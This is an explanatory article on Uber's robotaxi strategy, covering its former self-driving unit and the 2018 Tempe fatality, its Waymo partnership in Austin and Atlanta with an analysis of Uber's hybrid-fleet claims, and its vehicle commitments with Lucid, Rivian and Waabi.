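# Uber's plan to commit $10 billion and bring 120,000 robotaxis onto its network

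## Background: how robotaxis and ride-hailing work, and Uber's first attempt at self-driving (to 2024)

Uber is an American company whose apps sell car rides, meal deliveries and freight haulage in more than 70 countries. On 5 August 2026 its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that Uber expected to commit more than $10 billion to self-driving vehicles over the coming years, and that partner companies had committed about 120,000 such vehicles to its network. Self-driving vehicles were then available on Uber in seven cities, and he said the company was on track for as many as 15 by the end of the year, according to Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026).

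Uber said that it expected to commit $10 billion, that its partners had promised the 120,000 vehicles, and that it hoped to reach up to 15 cities in 2026. Some press reports made these plans sound firmer. TechSpot wrote that Uber planned to spend about $10 billion to deploy the vehicles and expected to run services in at least 15 cities that year.

### What a robotaxi service needs

An autonomous vehicle (AV) drives itself, and a robotaxi is an AV that the public can pay to ride in. The hardest part to build is the driving software, which receives data about the street many times a second from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The software sorts detected objects into classes such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, predicts where each will move next, plans a path around them, and steers and brakes to follow it. Each step depends on the one before,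 so an early mistake affects all the later ones.

Some robotaxi developers design a vehicle around their software, while others add sensors and computers to existing car models. Either way, the robotaxi usually works only inside an area its developer has chosen and tested, so a customer whose trip ends outside that area needs another kind of ride.

The service also needs permission to charge for rides, and the authority that grants it varies by location. American states write many of their own rules for AVs, and some, including California, require separate permits for testing and for carrying paying passengers. In London, a car that takes bookings needs a Private Hire Vehicle license. Wayve, a British developer of driving software, had obtained these licenses for its vehicles shortly before Uber's August announcement.

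Robotaxis have no driver to charge, clean and repair them between rides or park them overnight, so a large fleet needs depots with chargers and staff. The company that runs the depots is called the fleet operator. Robotaxis also rely on remote assistance, a team of people in an office who can look through a vehicle's cameras when the software cannot resolve a situation, such as a closed road or a police officer waving traffic through. The assistant usually picks an option or suggests a path, and the vehicle's software still steers.

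Finally, the service needs customers at all hours. Demand for rides rises and falls through the day. A human driver can go home when it falls, but a robotaxi's owner keeps paying for the vehicle while it stands idle. Khosrowshahi built his pitch to investors on this point. Uber argued that besides a good automated driver, a robotaxi business needs steady demand, dispatch, charging, financing, insurance and dealings with regulators, and it offered to supply these other parts to any developer that wanted them.

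Some robotaxis carry a safety operator, a person in the vehicle who watches the system and can take over, while fully driverless vehicles run without one. The operator has to be paid, so a supervised robotaxi saves little or nothing over an ordinary taxi. When it finishes a trip without incident, outsiders also cannot tell how much the operator contributed. Announcements often count both kinds of vehicle together. *Uber Is the Elizabeth Taylor of the Autonomy Economy*, from the industry newsletter The Road to Autonomy, noted that the seven cities Uber counted in August 2026 included both supervised and unsupervised vehicles.

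A robotaxi developer can sell rides directly, through another company, or both. Waymo, the AV company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells rides through its own app, which makes it a first-party service. When a customer books the same kind of vehicle through Uber, it is a third-party service, and the developer gives up part of the fare and some contact with the customer in return for access to Uber's customers. Uber expects many developers to use both channels, much as hotels take bookings on their own websites and through travel sites. Uber can also offer a hybrid network, which serves one pool of customers with robotaxis and human drivers, depending on which suits the trip.

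### Where the money from a ride goes

Uber's ordinary business avoids most of these costs because its drivers supply their own cars and pay for fuel and repairs. Investors call such a business asset-light because the company does not own the equipment used to provide its service.

Uber's gross bookings are the total value that customers pay through its apps before drivers, couriers and merchants get their share. Its take rate is the part of gross bookings that it keeps as revenue. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) includes the screens from a ride in Columbus, Ohio, on which the driver earned $14.55 and Uber received $13.49. Leaving aside taxes and tips, the trip added $28.04 to gross bookings, and Uber's take rate was 48 percent.

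An Uber spokesperson told The Markup that trips like this were not necessarily representative. Uber does not charge a fixed percentage, and it tells drivers in *Service Fee, explained* that its portion may vary from trip to trip. But the Columbus figure is not an extreme outlier. Consumer Reports had volunteers in Portland, Oregon, book rides with drivers who had agreed to take part, then compared the riders' and drivers' receipts. Uber and its rival Lyft took between 43 and 49.5 percent of each fare.

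Much of that money goes to insurance. Uber tells its drivers that American states require it to carry commercial insurance for riders and drivers during a ride, and the premiums come out of the company's share of the fare. Gridwise, which analyzes gig-work data, estimated that insurance takes 21 percent of an average fare, according to The Drive's *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone*. On the Columbus trip that would be $5.89, leaving Uber $7.60, or 27 percent of the total, to cover card fees, customer support, computing, marketing and staff before any profit. This calculation is rough because it applies a later average to a 2022 trip, and insurance costs vary even within one metropolitan area. Gridwise's *The 2026 Insurance Fees Report* found that insurance took 18.3 percent of the customer's price in Chicago's 20 lowest-income zip codes, compared with 12.5 percent in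 the rest of the metropolitan area.

Uber's *2025 Annual Report* gives gross bookings of $193.5 billion and revenue of $52.0 billion across rides, deliveries and freight in every country where the company operates, a take rate of 27 percent. Income from operations was $5.6 billion, or about three cents for each dollar customers spent.

Accounting can change Uber's take rate even when nothing about the rides changes. In most markets, Uber treats itself as an agent connecting driver and customer, so it leaves the driver's pay out of its revenue. In some places, it is legally responsible for the ride, so it counts the whole fare as revenue and the driver's pay as a cost. When Uber changed its business model in the United Kingdom, it began subtracting driver payments from revenue instead of counting them as a cost. This reduced revenue in the second quarter of 2026 by $1.1 billion, though Uber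 says it did not affect the underlying economics. Revenue that quarter was $14.2 billion on gross bookings of $58.0 billion, a take rate of 24 percent. Without the change, the take rate would have been 26 percent.

The largest payment on the Columbus trip was the driver's $14.55. A robotaxi removes that payment, but someone then has to pay for the car, its electricity, its cleaning and the remote assistants. Uber first planned to capture the driver's share by building self-driving technology itself.

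### The Advanced Technologies Group

Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber and ran it until 2017, called autonomous vehicles "existential" to the company, according to Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019). A competitor that didn't have to pay drivers could undercut Uber's prices. In 2015 Uber set up the Advanced Technologies Group in Pittsburgh, staffed partly with robotics researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. The group began with 40 researchers and grew to about 1,000 people by 2019, according to VentureBeat's *Uber’s 250 autonomous cars have driven millions of miles*.

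Uber's spending also rose. Its research spending on self-driving and a few other projects, including flying cars, was $230 million in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, a total of nearly $1.1 billion, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Carrier Management, 2019). By the time of the listing, ATG had built more than 250 self-driving vehicles. It had carried some passengers during testing, at one stage offering free rides, but stopped in November 2017 to concentrate on development.

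The fullest account of how Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) worked is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a pedestrian's death. In Tempe, Arizona, ATG kept 40 modified Volvo XC90s and employed 254 safety operators, whom it called vehicle operators. Their job was to monitor the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake.

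On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those Volvos had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before hitting her, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was traveling at about 45 miles per hour. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never correctly predicted her path. ATG later changed the software so that it could predict a pedestrian crossing mid-block and would keep using an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it.

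The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, and ATG had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, leaving that to the operator. ATG also kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking off whenever its own software was driving. The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her.

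The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed ATG's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing causes, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. ATG had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Until autumn 2017, each test vehicle had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. ATG then gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more vehicles. It had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the footage, even though its checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the NTSB, called the collision the "last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not put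 safety first, as Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reported.

Besides Uber's failings, the agency listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of AV testing. The state had no application process in which anyone would have examined ATG's plan for keeping its operators attentive.

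ATG stopped testing on public roads the next day, and a week later Arizona's governor suspended its right to test in the state. ATG resumed testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car, real-time monitoring of their attention, and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also rewrote the rule that had held back hard braking. In ATG's simulation of the Tempe crash, a later version of its software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact. When the NTSB adopted its findings in November 2019, ATG was still testing only on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

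### Why Uber sold the unit, and what it kept

In its 2019 prospectus, Uber was already telling investors to expect "a long period of hybrid autonomy", in which AVs would arrive gradually for particular uses while human drivers went on serving most customers, as quoted in MediaPost's *Uber Files for IPO, Hedges Bets on Driverless Cars*. This prediction was an early form of the hybrid network idea. It also weakened the case for owning the technology, because a company that expects to depend on drivers for many years has less reason to fear being a little late to driverless cars.

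In 2019 Toyota and the parts maker Denso together invested $667 million in ATG, and SoftBank's Vision Fund added $333 million. The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion, according to an announcement by Toyota's law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton (*Debevoise Advises Toyota as an Investor in Uber’s Advanced Technologies Group*, 2020). But ATG was burning roughly $500 million a year, so the $1 billion covered about two years of spending. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020), citing people familiar with the unit, reported that by autumn 2020 ATG was on course to run out of funds by the end of 2021.

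Cost and delay explain the sale better than the crash alone does. SoftBank, the venture firm Benchmark and other investors had spent months privately urging Khosrowshahi to rethink the strategy. Uber wanted to turn a profit in 2021 and was cutting expensive projects, and the whole industry had learned that self-driving would take far longer than expected. Chapman and Hull also listed the Tempe death and a damaging lawsuit by Waymo among ATG's troubles. The crash halted ATG's road testing for nine months, after which it was limited to a one-mile loop while Waymo was logging millions of miles. ATG needed years more funding, which its owners no longer wanted to provide.

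On 7 December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer ATG to Aurora Innovation, a self-driving company whose chief executive, Chris Urmson, had earlier led the Google team that became Waymo. Aurora had about 600 employees and ATG about 1,200. Aurora paid in shares, while Uber put in cash. Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives Uber's investment as $400 million and its expected stake in Aurora as about 26 percent. Including the shares going to ATG's other investors and its staff, the total stake was about 40 percent. The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion, which made Uber's stake worth about $2.6 billion on paper. It valued ATG at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion a year earlier, according to Reuters figures in Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020). The transaction closed in January 2021.

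Uber therefore no longer had the engineers, the test fleet or the annual losses. It had a stake in Aurora, a seat on Aurora's board for Khosrowshahi, and a route back to self-driving rides. Chapman and Hull described a guarantee that Aurora's vehicles would launch on Uber's network, but according to Uber's filing, the companies had agreed only to collaborate on launching and commercializing them.

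Aurora (2020) announced that trucks would come first, with passenger vehicles to follow. In October 2025 the company was still adding trucks rather than passenger vehicles, on a driverless freight route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Uber still owned its Aurora shares in 2025 and recorded an unrealized loss of $802 million on them for the year.

### Renting the driver from others

With no system of its own and none coming soon from Aurora, Uber turned to other developers. Its most important partner was Waymo, which had sued Uber in 2017, accusing it of using stolen trade secrets. The two settled in February 2018, a month before the Tempe crash. They announced a partnership in May 2023, and that October Uber began offering some customers in Phoenix rides in Waymo's fully driverless cars.

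A customer in Phoenix requested an Uber ride in the usual way. If a Waymo was available and suited the trip, the app could offer one, and the customer could accept it or ask for a human driver instead. Waymo also continued to sell rides in the city through its own app, using the same technology. The experiment cost Uber little because Waymo supplied the cars and the driving system, but it left Uber dependent on a partner that had its own app and could do without Uber's customers. The Phoenix arrangement has since ended.

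By early 2025 Uber had several self-driving partners, including WeRide, a Chinese developer, and Wayve, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Uber CEO says the company is ‘well-positioned’ on autonomous vehicles*. It had also signed up Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that was by then being closed. Uber lost a supplier, whereas under its old strategy it would have had to pay for such a failure itself. But Paul Miller, an analyst at Forrester, told Nolan in February 2025 that Uber was "not earning much money from autonomous vehicles today".

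## Austin, Atlanta and the case for mixing robotaxis with human drivers (2025 to February 2026)

Uber's arrangement with Waymo in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, went further than the one in Phoenix. Waymo agreed to offer its cars there only through Uber's app, and Uber took over much of the daily work of running them. By early 2026, the two cities supplied most of Uber's evidence that robotaxis do better on a network that also has human drivers.

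### How the service worked

The cars were Waymo's electric Jaguar I-PACEs, and they ran fully driverless. Waymo (2024) announced that it would remain responsible for testing and operating the driving system, roadside assistance and some customer support. Uber would dispatch the cars and manage cleaning, repairs and the depots. The fleet operator Avomo, formerly Moove Cars, did the cleaning, maintenance and charging, according to Axios' *Uber riders might find no one in the driver's seat* (2025).

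Uber opened the Austin service to the public on 4 March 2025, in an area of 37 square miles around the city center (Uber, 2025). Atlanta followed on 24 June with 65 square miles. Writing for Uber in *Atlanta*, Maredia (2025) reported that Austin had 100 Waymo cars by then. By February 2026, Uber counted "hundreds" in the two cities together.

As in Phoenix, customers could not order a robotaxi specifically, but the app might offer them one at no extra cost when they requested an ordinary ride. They could improve their chances of getting a Waymo by changing a preference in the app's settings. In Atlanta, the trip had to start and end inside the operating area, which excluded the airport, according to Uber's launch notice as quoted by TipRanks.

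Waymo told riders that it could not guarantee them one of its cars and that it gave priority to requests close to an available car. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, later called the experience a "crapshoot" for riders, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), and Waymo plans to open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028.

### The go-to-market puzzle

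A month before the Austin launch, Uber published a long statement on AVs, titled Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight, with its quarterly results. In it, Khosrowshahi argued that the technology was advancing quickly but that selling it widely would take much longer, because five pieces of a "go-to-market puzzle" had to fit together. Constellation Research's *Uber outlines its autonomous vehicle plan* quotes the list: a safety record consistently better than a human's, regulations that allow the service, affordable vehicles built in large numbers, good operations on the ground, and a network that keeps the vehicles busy while coping with variable demand.

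None of the five was finished. Khosrowshahi credited Waymo with leading on safety, but expected risk to rise as the number of developers grew. American rules differed from state to state. Converting existing car models pushed the cost of a vehicle above $200,000. A robotaxi might drive 100,000 miles a year, so it would need far more charging and servicing than a private car.

Uber had little control over the first three pieces, but it could help with operations and claimed to have the fifth already. Khosrowshahi said that even the cheapest fleet would earn little if its cars stood idle, and that a busy fleet of fixed size would still fail customers at peak times. At that point Uber had only its Phoenix experience to support the claim, but a year later it had numbers from Austin and Atlanta.

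### Sizing a fleet for Saturday night

Uber made the argument most fully in its *Q4 2025 Earnings Autonomous Vehicles Spotlight* (2026), where it tried to correct what it saw as five mistaken beliefs among investors. One was that a robotaxi developer could keep its vehicles busy without help.

Uber's case for mixing robotaxis with human drivers starts with uneven demand. In Austin, a typical Monday brings about 45 percent as many ride requests as a Saturday, and demand at the quietest point of a day is about 5 percent of the weekly peak. A company with only robotaxis has the same number of cars all week. If it buys enough for Saturday night, most sit idle on Monday morning, but if it buys fewer, it has to turn Saturday customers away or make them wait.

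Uber's answer is to operate its network like an electricity grid, where some power stations run all the time and others start only when demand rises. Robotaxis provide the steady "base load", and human drivers cover the peaks.

For example, an imaginary city gets 1,000 ride requests an hour for two hours on Saturday, 600 an hour for six hours, 300 for ten and 50 for six, a total of 8,900. On Monday, the same blocks of hours bring 350, 250, 150 and 50 requests an hour, a total of 4,000. These numbers match both of Uber's ratios. In this city, each robotaxi can complete two trips an hour, and robotaxis get every ride they can take.

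| Network | Robotaxis | Trips per robotaxi, Saturday | Trips per robotaxi, Monday | Requests turned away, both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis only, enough for the peak | 500 | 17.8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Robotaxis only, smaller fleet | 150 | 38.0 | 26.0 | 3,300 of 12,900 |
| Hybrid network | 150, plus drivers | 38.0 | 26.0 | 0 |

The company with 500 cars serves everybody, but each car averages 13 trips a day. With 150 cars, the average rises to 32, but a quarter of requests go unserved. The hybrid network also averages 32 trips per robotaxi, and human drivers serve the other 3,300 customers.

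In this simple version, the 150 robotaxis are equally busy with and without the drivers because there are few robotaxis relative to demand. The drivers make sure nobody goes without a ride. A high number of trips per vehicle per day therefore doesn't by itself show that a hybrid network is working, since a robotaxi company with too few cars could report the same number.

Uber's argument also assumes that someone who can't get a car on Saturday night may not open the app on Monday morning, so a small robotaxi-only fleet eventually loses quiet-hour trips too. Uber wrote that reliability, combined with competitive prices, was the best single predictor of a healthy ride service. It also said that robotaxi companies in San Francisco had steadily increased spending on promotions during 2025, which it took as a sign that their cars lacked customers in slow hours.

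Uber could also send idle robotaxis to deliver Uber Eats meals in slow periods, an option it said Waymo and Tesla lacked (Axios, *Uber sees opportunity, not threat, in robotaxis*, 2026).

### Places and days that robotaxis miss

Uber made a similar argument about geography. Its 20 largest American cities account for about 30 percent of its US gross bookings and 25 percent of its US profits. The rest comes from smaller cities, suburbs and rural areas, where Uber expects human drivers to provide most rides for the next five to ten years. Around 40 percent of its American riders also take trips outside their home city. Customers who want one app for all their trips need a network that includes human drivers.

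Some of the largest cities were also closed to robotaxis. Uber said New York, Boston and Chicago lacked permissive rules, and New York alone provides more than a tenth of its American trips. Three-quarters of Uber's trips in New York start or end outside Manhattan, so a robotaxi service limited to Manhattan would miss most of the market even if it were allowed to operate.

Robotaxis also sometimes stop running. In December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo told the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Uber said its own drivers kept working and picked up stranded customers. During winter storms in late January 2026, Uber removed robotaxis from its network in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas at its partners' request, and reported no noticeable effect on customers.

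The storms are weaker evidence than the blackout. Uber could remove the robotaxis easily because its drivers were already carrying most passengers. If robotaxis one day provide most rides in a city, many of those drivers will have found other work, and Uber can't assume they will come back for a snowstorm.

### What Uber measured

Uber estimated that a robotaxi on its network in Austin or Atlanta completed about 30 percent more trips per day than one in other major AV markets, and more than twice as many as one in Los Angeles. Customers waited about 25 percent less time for a robotaxi. Uber said the results had stayed stable as it added cars and expanded the operating areas.

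The comparison group was San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in the last quarter of 2025. Uber had its own records for Austin and Atlanta but had to estimate the performance of other companies' cars. According to a note to the chart, it used a weighted average drawn from California Public Utilities Commission filings, third-party data and external reports. Khosrowshahi gave investors the same 30 percent figure on Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), attributing it to "publicly available data".

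Uber also reported that growth had sped up in the two cities. The yearly growth rate of first-time riders rose by nine percentage points between the month before each launch and the second half of 2025, and the growth rate of trips per rider rose by three points. These figures cover all Uber rides in the robotaxi areas, including those with human drivers. Uber used them to argue that robotaxis bring in new customers as well as taking trips from drivers.

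In spring 2025 Khosrowshahi said that the average Waymo in Austin completed more trips per day than 99 percent of the drivers there, as quoted in Tarmac Life's *Robotaxi’s are outperforming humans in Austin*. This earlier figure attracted more attention but is less informative, because drivers sleep and many work only part of the day. A robotaxi available around the clock should complete more trips per day than nearly all of them, even if it spends many hours waiting.

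### How well the numbers hold up

The 30 percent figure depends on how many cars Waymo was running in California, which is hard to establish. Abdelhalim's May 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*, describes the California filings as "highly redacted". The public monthly figures covered trips, passengers and miles but not the number of vehicles, so Uber presumably took that number from other sources.

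A small error in the number of cars greatly changes the average trips per car. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, a compilation of the same filings, gives 3.9 million requested Waymo trips in California in the last quarter of 2025. Waymo fulfilled 95.5 percent of them, or about 40,000 trips a day. Each car would have averaged 27 trips a day in a fleet of 1,500, but 20 in a fleet of 2,000. That difference is as large as the advantage Uber claimed.

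Uber's choice of comparison cities also helps its case. Uber estimates that a robotaxi in Los Angeles completes about half as many trips a day as one in San Francisco. The cars on Uber's network more than doubled the Los Angeles figure, so they were at least roughly level with San Francisco's, but Uber didn't publish how far ahead of San Francisco they were. If they were only level, the whole 30 percent lead came from the comparison with Los Angeles and Phoenix. That would still be a respectable result, since Uber described San Francisco as an unusually easy market, with dense population, high incomes and short trips. But Waymo reached that level in San Francisco without human drivers.

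Phoenix also complicates the comparison, because Uber counted it among the first-party markets even though Uber customers there could also be matched with Waymo cars at the time. The same Spotlight lists the city as one where AVs were live on Uber. Axios described the comparison as one with "robotaxi-only platforms", which implies a clearer separation than there is in the data.

The size of the operating areas could also explain part of the difference, because a car can make more trips in a day if they are short. Austin's area was 37 square miles at launch, while Waymo's in metropolitan Phoenix already covered more than 225 in 2023, according to Waymo (2023). Uber said its figures held steady as the areas grew, which counts against this explanation, but it published no trip lengths for Austin or Atlanta. The share of the day a car spends carrying paying passengers would be a fairer measure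 than its number of trips.

The comparison of pickup times has a different problem. On Uber, Waymo gave priority to requests close to an available car, and Uber could send a human driver to everyone else. On Waymo's own app, a customer far from the nearest car still has to wait for it. The average wait for a robotaxi will therefore be shorter on Uber, even with identical cars and traffic. Having human drivers does help, because the robotaxis spend less time driving to distant customers, but it doesn't mean that a given customer in Austin would have waited 25 percent longer on a robotaxi-only service.

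Evidence from Waymo's own service partly supports Uber's claim that a hybrid network reduces the miles and time robotaxis spend without passengers. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars in California carried a passenger for only 54 percent of the miles they drove between August 2023 and December 2025. By the end of that period, a car waited about 18 minutes between passenger trips.

But the waits had been getting shorter, by about 3 percent a month on average, while the service grew quickly. Earlier research cited by Abdelhalim estimated that ordinary ride-hailing cars travel more than 40 percent of their miles without a paying passenger. That is about the same share as Waymo's cars, but drivers bear most of the cost themselves, so it doesn't show up in a robotaxi owner's accounts.

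Uber also said that robotaxi services in San Francisco were "leaving a lot of demand on the table" at peak hours. Waymo's fulfillment rate, which stayed between 95 and 96 percent in every quarter of 2025, does not rule this out, because it counts only people who requested a ride. It leaves out anyone who sees a 20-minute wait, closes the app and opens Uber instead.

### Small fleets are easy to keep busy

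The results from Austin and Atlanta are least useful for predicting what would happen with far more robotaxis in each city, which is what Uber is planning for. In the imaginary city above, 25 robotaxis could stay busy every hour of both days, because even the quietest hour has 50 requests. Those 25 cars would carry 19 percent of all trips.

Austin seems to have been near that point. Sacra's *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu* puts Waymo's share of Uber rides in the city at 20 percent. If that is right, the robotaxis were taking about as many trips as a fleet can while staying busy almost all the time, and Uber had not yet faced the harder task of finding enough trips at night for a fleet larger than demand.

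That task gets harder as the fleet grows. If the hybrid network in the example doubled its fleet from 150 robotaxis to 300, average trips per robotaxi would fall from 32 a day to 20. Human drivers would still cover the Saturday peak, but there would be too few customers at four in the morning to keep the robotaxis busy. Lower prices or meal deliveries might add demand and make the drop smaller.

The cars were also all Waymo's, so the results in Austin and Atlanta don't separate the effect of Uber's network from the appeal of an established robotaxi. Customers may have accepted the offer because they wanted to try a Waymo, and they might respond differently to a less familiar vehicle with a safety operator in the front seat. But a small developer without a popular app of its own has more to gain from Uber's customers than Waymo does. The Road to Autonomy made this point after the February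 2026 announcement, arguing that the case for Uber's network may hold for its 20 or more smaller partners but not necessarily for Waymo and Tesla.

### Did the robotaxis cause the growth?

In November 2025, growth in Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta was more than twice that in the rest of the country, but Khosrowshahi said on Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that it was "too soon to tell" whether robotaxis were the cause. By February 2026, Uber was telling investors that early data supported its belief that robotaxis would expand the market.

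Growth continued, but Uber's business was also speeding up across the United States in the same months, which its managers attributed to other causes, including stable prices and suburban expansion. Uber's trips in San Francisco also accelerated in 2025 and grew faster than in the rest of the country, although Uber had no robotaxis there. Uber read this as evidence that robotaxis enlarge the whole market, whoever runs them, but it could equally mean that ride-hailing was growing in such cities for unrelated reasons. A proper test would compare Austin and Atlanta with similar cities that had no robotaxis, but Uber's chart compares them only with its top 20 American cities as a group.

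There is better evidence for the general idea that more cars attract more customers. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (2026) studied a natural experiment at Lyft, in which a change to the platform led drivers to work more, and found that the extra supply caused riders to open the app more often and complete more of the rides they requested. Preliminary results also suggested increasing returns to scale, meaning that a given percentage increase in drivers and customers produced a larger percentage increase in rides. The effect on demand was concentrated in a few very busy areas. A few hundred robotaxis in a city center might have a similar effect, but the extra supply in the study came from human drivers, so it didn't test that.

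### What independent research says about mixed fleets

Researchers have studied networks with both robotaxis and human drivers for several years, mostly with mathematical models. *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) reviews this work and describes a common approach that closely resembles Uber's. The robotaxis are committed capacity, which the company controls and pays for at all hours. The drivers are flexible capacity, and each decides whether to work by comparing expected earnings with what they could earn elsewhere.

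The most direct support for Uber comes from *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Ride-Hailing Platforms with Strategic Human Drivers* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which models a city where the company assigns robotaxis to regions and drivers choose their own. The paper proves that when the company maximizes its profit and drivers serve any customers at all, every robotaxi is fully used. The company keeps all of a robotaxi's fare but only a commission on a driver's, so it has no reason to leave a robotaxi idle while a driver takes a trip.

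In their model, giving robotaxis first choice of trips, as in the table above, is not always the most profitable rule. Drivers tend to wait in the best areas and avoid driving empty to distant ones, so the company can earn more by leaving them some of the good trips and sending robotaxis where drivers won't go. In a city with two regions, always putting robotaxis first costs the company at most 20 percent of the profit it could have made.

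However, Gao and colleagues assume that demand stays constant over time. They prove that mixing helps when demand is uneven across a city, but they don't model the daily peaks and troughs that Uber's case relies on.

*Mixed Autonomy in Ride-Sharing Networks* (2019) gives weaker support for combining robotaxis with human drivers. In one example from its model, a mixture was best only when a robotaxi cost between about 90.5 and 91.8 percent as much as a human-driven car. Below that range the company did best with robotaxis alone, and above it with drivers alone. In another example, mixing was never best. Drivers kept an advantage even when robotaxis were slightly cheaper, because the company could use drivers for one-way trips to popular destinations. The narrow range suggests that hybrid networks could be temporary, although a model that included daily peaks in demand would probably show drivers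 remaining useful for longer.

The closest test of the peak-and-trough argument is a case study of Chicago without human drivers. *Sharing economy in the era of full automation* (2026) simulated a company that owns some AVs and rents others from private owners when it needs them. With 500 cars of its own, the company rented extra ones only at peak hours, and with more than 900 it rented hardly any. Enlarging its own fleet added many hours in which cars stood idle or drove empty, but barely changed the share of customers served because it was already close to 100 percent.

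This matches Uber's reasoning well, but it also shows that the flexible cars could be driverless. Tesla has proposed that its customers lend their cars to its robotaxi network. But Sherwood News pointed out that owners tend to want their cars at the same busy times when the network would need them.

The Chicago simulation leaves out the price of the vehicles, and much of Uber's case depends on it. In the imaginary city, a company without drivers would need 350 more robotaxis, each averaging fewer than five trips a day. If drivers earn $14.55 a trip, as the one in Columbus did, each extra car would save about $69 a day in drivers' pay. A $200,000 robotaxi that lasts five years costs $110 a day before charging, cleaning and repairs, so drivers are the cheaper way to cover the peak. At $100,000, the car costs $55 a day, and a robotaxi company could start to consider keeping spare cars for peaks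 such as Saturday night.

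## The deals behind the 120,000 vehicles (July 2025 to August 2026)

Uber had a few hundred robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta in February 2026. By August it was counting on about 120,000 around the world, almost none of which existed yet. Three deals, with the carmakers Lucid and Rivian and the software developer Waabi, appear to account for most of that number. Uber has promised to buy some of these vehicles. For others, the companies have only agreed that they may negotiate later, or have named a target without a date.

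### Adding up the deals

Uber's chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said on Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company was looking to deliver 120,000 "vehicle commitments" over the next few years. He gave them as an example of how Uber uses its own finances to support carmakers. Partners promise to put vehicles on Uber's network, and Uber in turn has made an offtake commitment for some of those vehicles, which is a promise to buy them or to guarantee that somebody else will.

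Krishnamurthy did not divide the total among partners, but the companies have announced the sizes of the three deals.

| Partner | Vehicle | Driving software | Number | Uber's investment in the partner | What Uber has agreed to | First city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid and Nuro | Lucid Gravity and Midsize | Nuro | At least 35,000, raised from 20,000 | $500 million in Lucid, undisclosed sum in Nuro | To buy them, directly or through fleet partners | San Francisco Bay Area, early 2027 |
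| Rivian, first phase | Rivian R2 | Rivian | 10,000 | Up to $1.25 billion, mostly tied to milestones | To buy an undisclosed minimum | San Francisco and Miami, 2028 |
| Rivian, later phase | Rivian R2 | Rivian | Up to 40,000 | Included above | To negotiate, from 2030 | None named |
| Waabi | None named | Waabi | At least 25,000 | $250 million tied to milestones, plus a share of a funding round | To fund development and deployment | None named |

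These rows add up to 110,000 vehicles. If Uber counted them all, about 10,000 would come from its other partners, including Nvidia, Wayve, Baidu, WeRide, Pony.ai, Zoox and Autobrains. If Uber left out the 40,000 vehicles in Rivian's later phase, the three deals total 70,000, and the other partners would have to supply 50,000. Uber seems more likely to have counted all 110,000 because that total is so close to 120,000, but this is an inference from the arithmetic.

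If it is right, Uber has no agreement to buy a third of the 120,000 vehicles, and another fifth are Waabi's, which have no delivery date. The largest group that Uber has promised to buy is Lucid's 35,000, or 29 percent of the total.

### Lucid and Nuro: an order for 35,000

Lucid makes luxury electric cars in Arizona, and Nuro develops driving software. In July 2025 they agreed with Uber to turn Lucid's Gravity, a large SUV, into a robotaxi. Manufacturing Business Technology reported that Uber aimed to deploy at least 20,000 over six years. Uber or its fleet partners would own and operate the cars, and customers could book them only through Uber.

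In Uber's earlier deals, the AV companies owned and operated the vehicles (Fortune, 2026). With Lucid, Uber agreed to arrange financing for the fleet. Under this new approach, which S&P Global (2026) calls a "hybrid asset model," Uber still sells rides in other companies' robotaxis but also invests in some vehicles and infrastructure to secure its supply. This gives Uber some protection, because Nuro can't pull Uber's cars from the app and offer them in its own, as Waymo can with the cars it owns.

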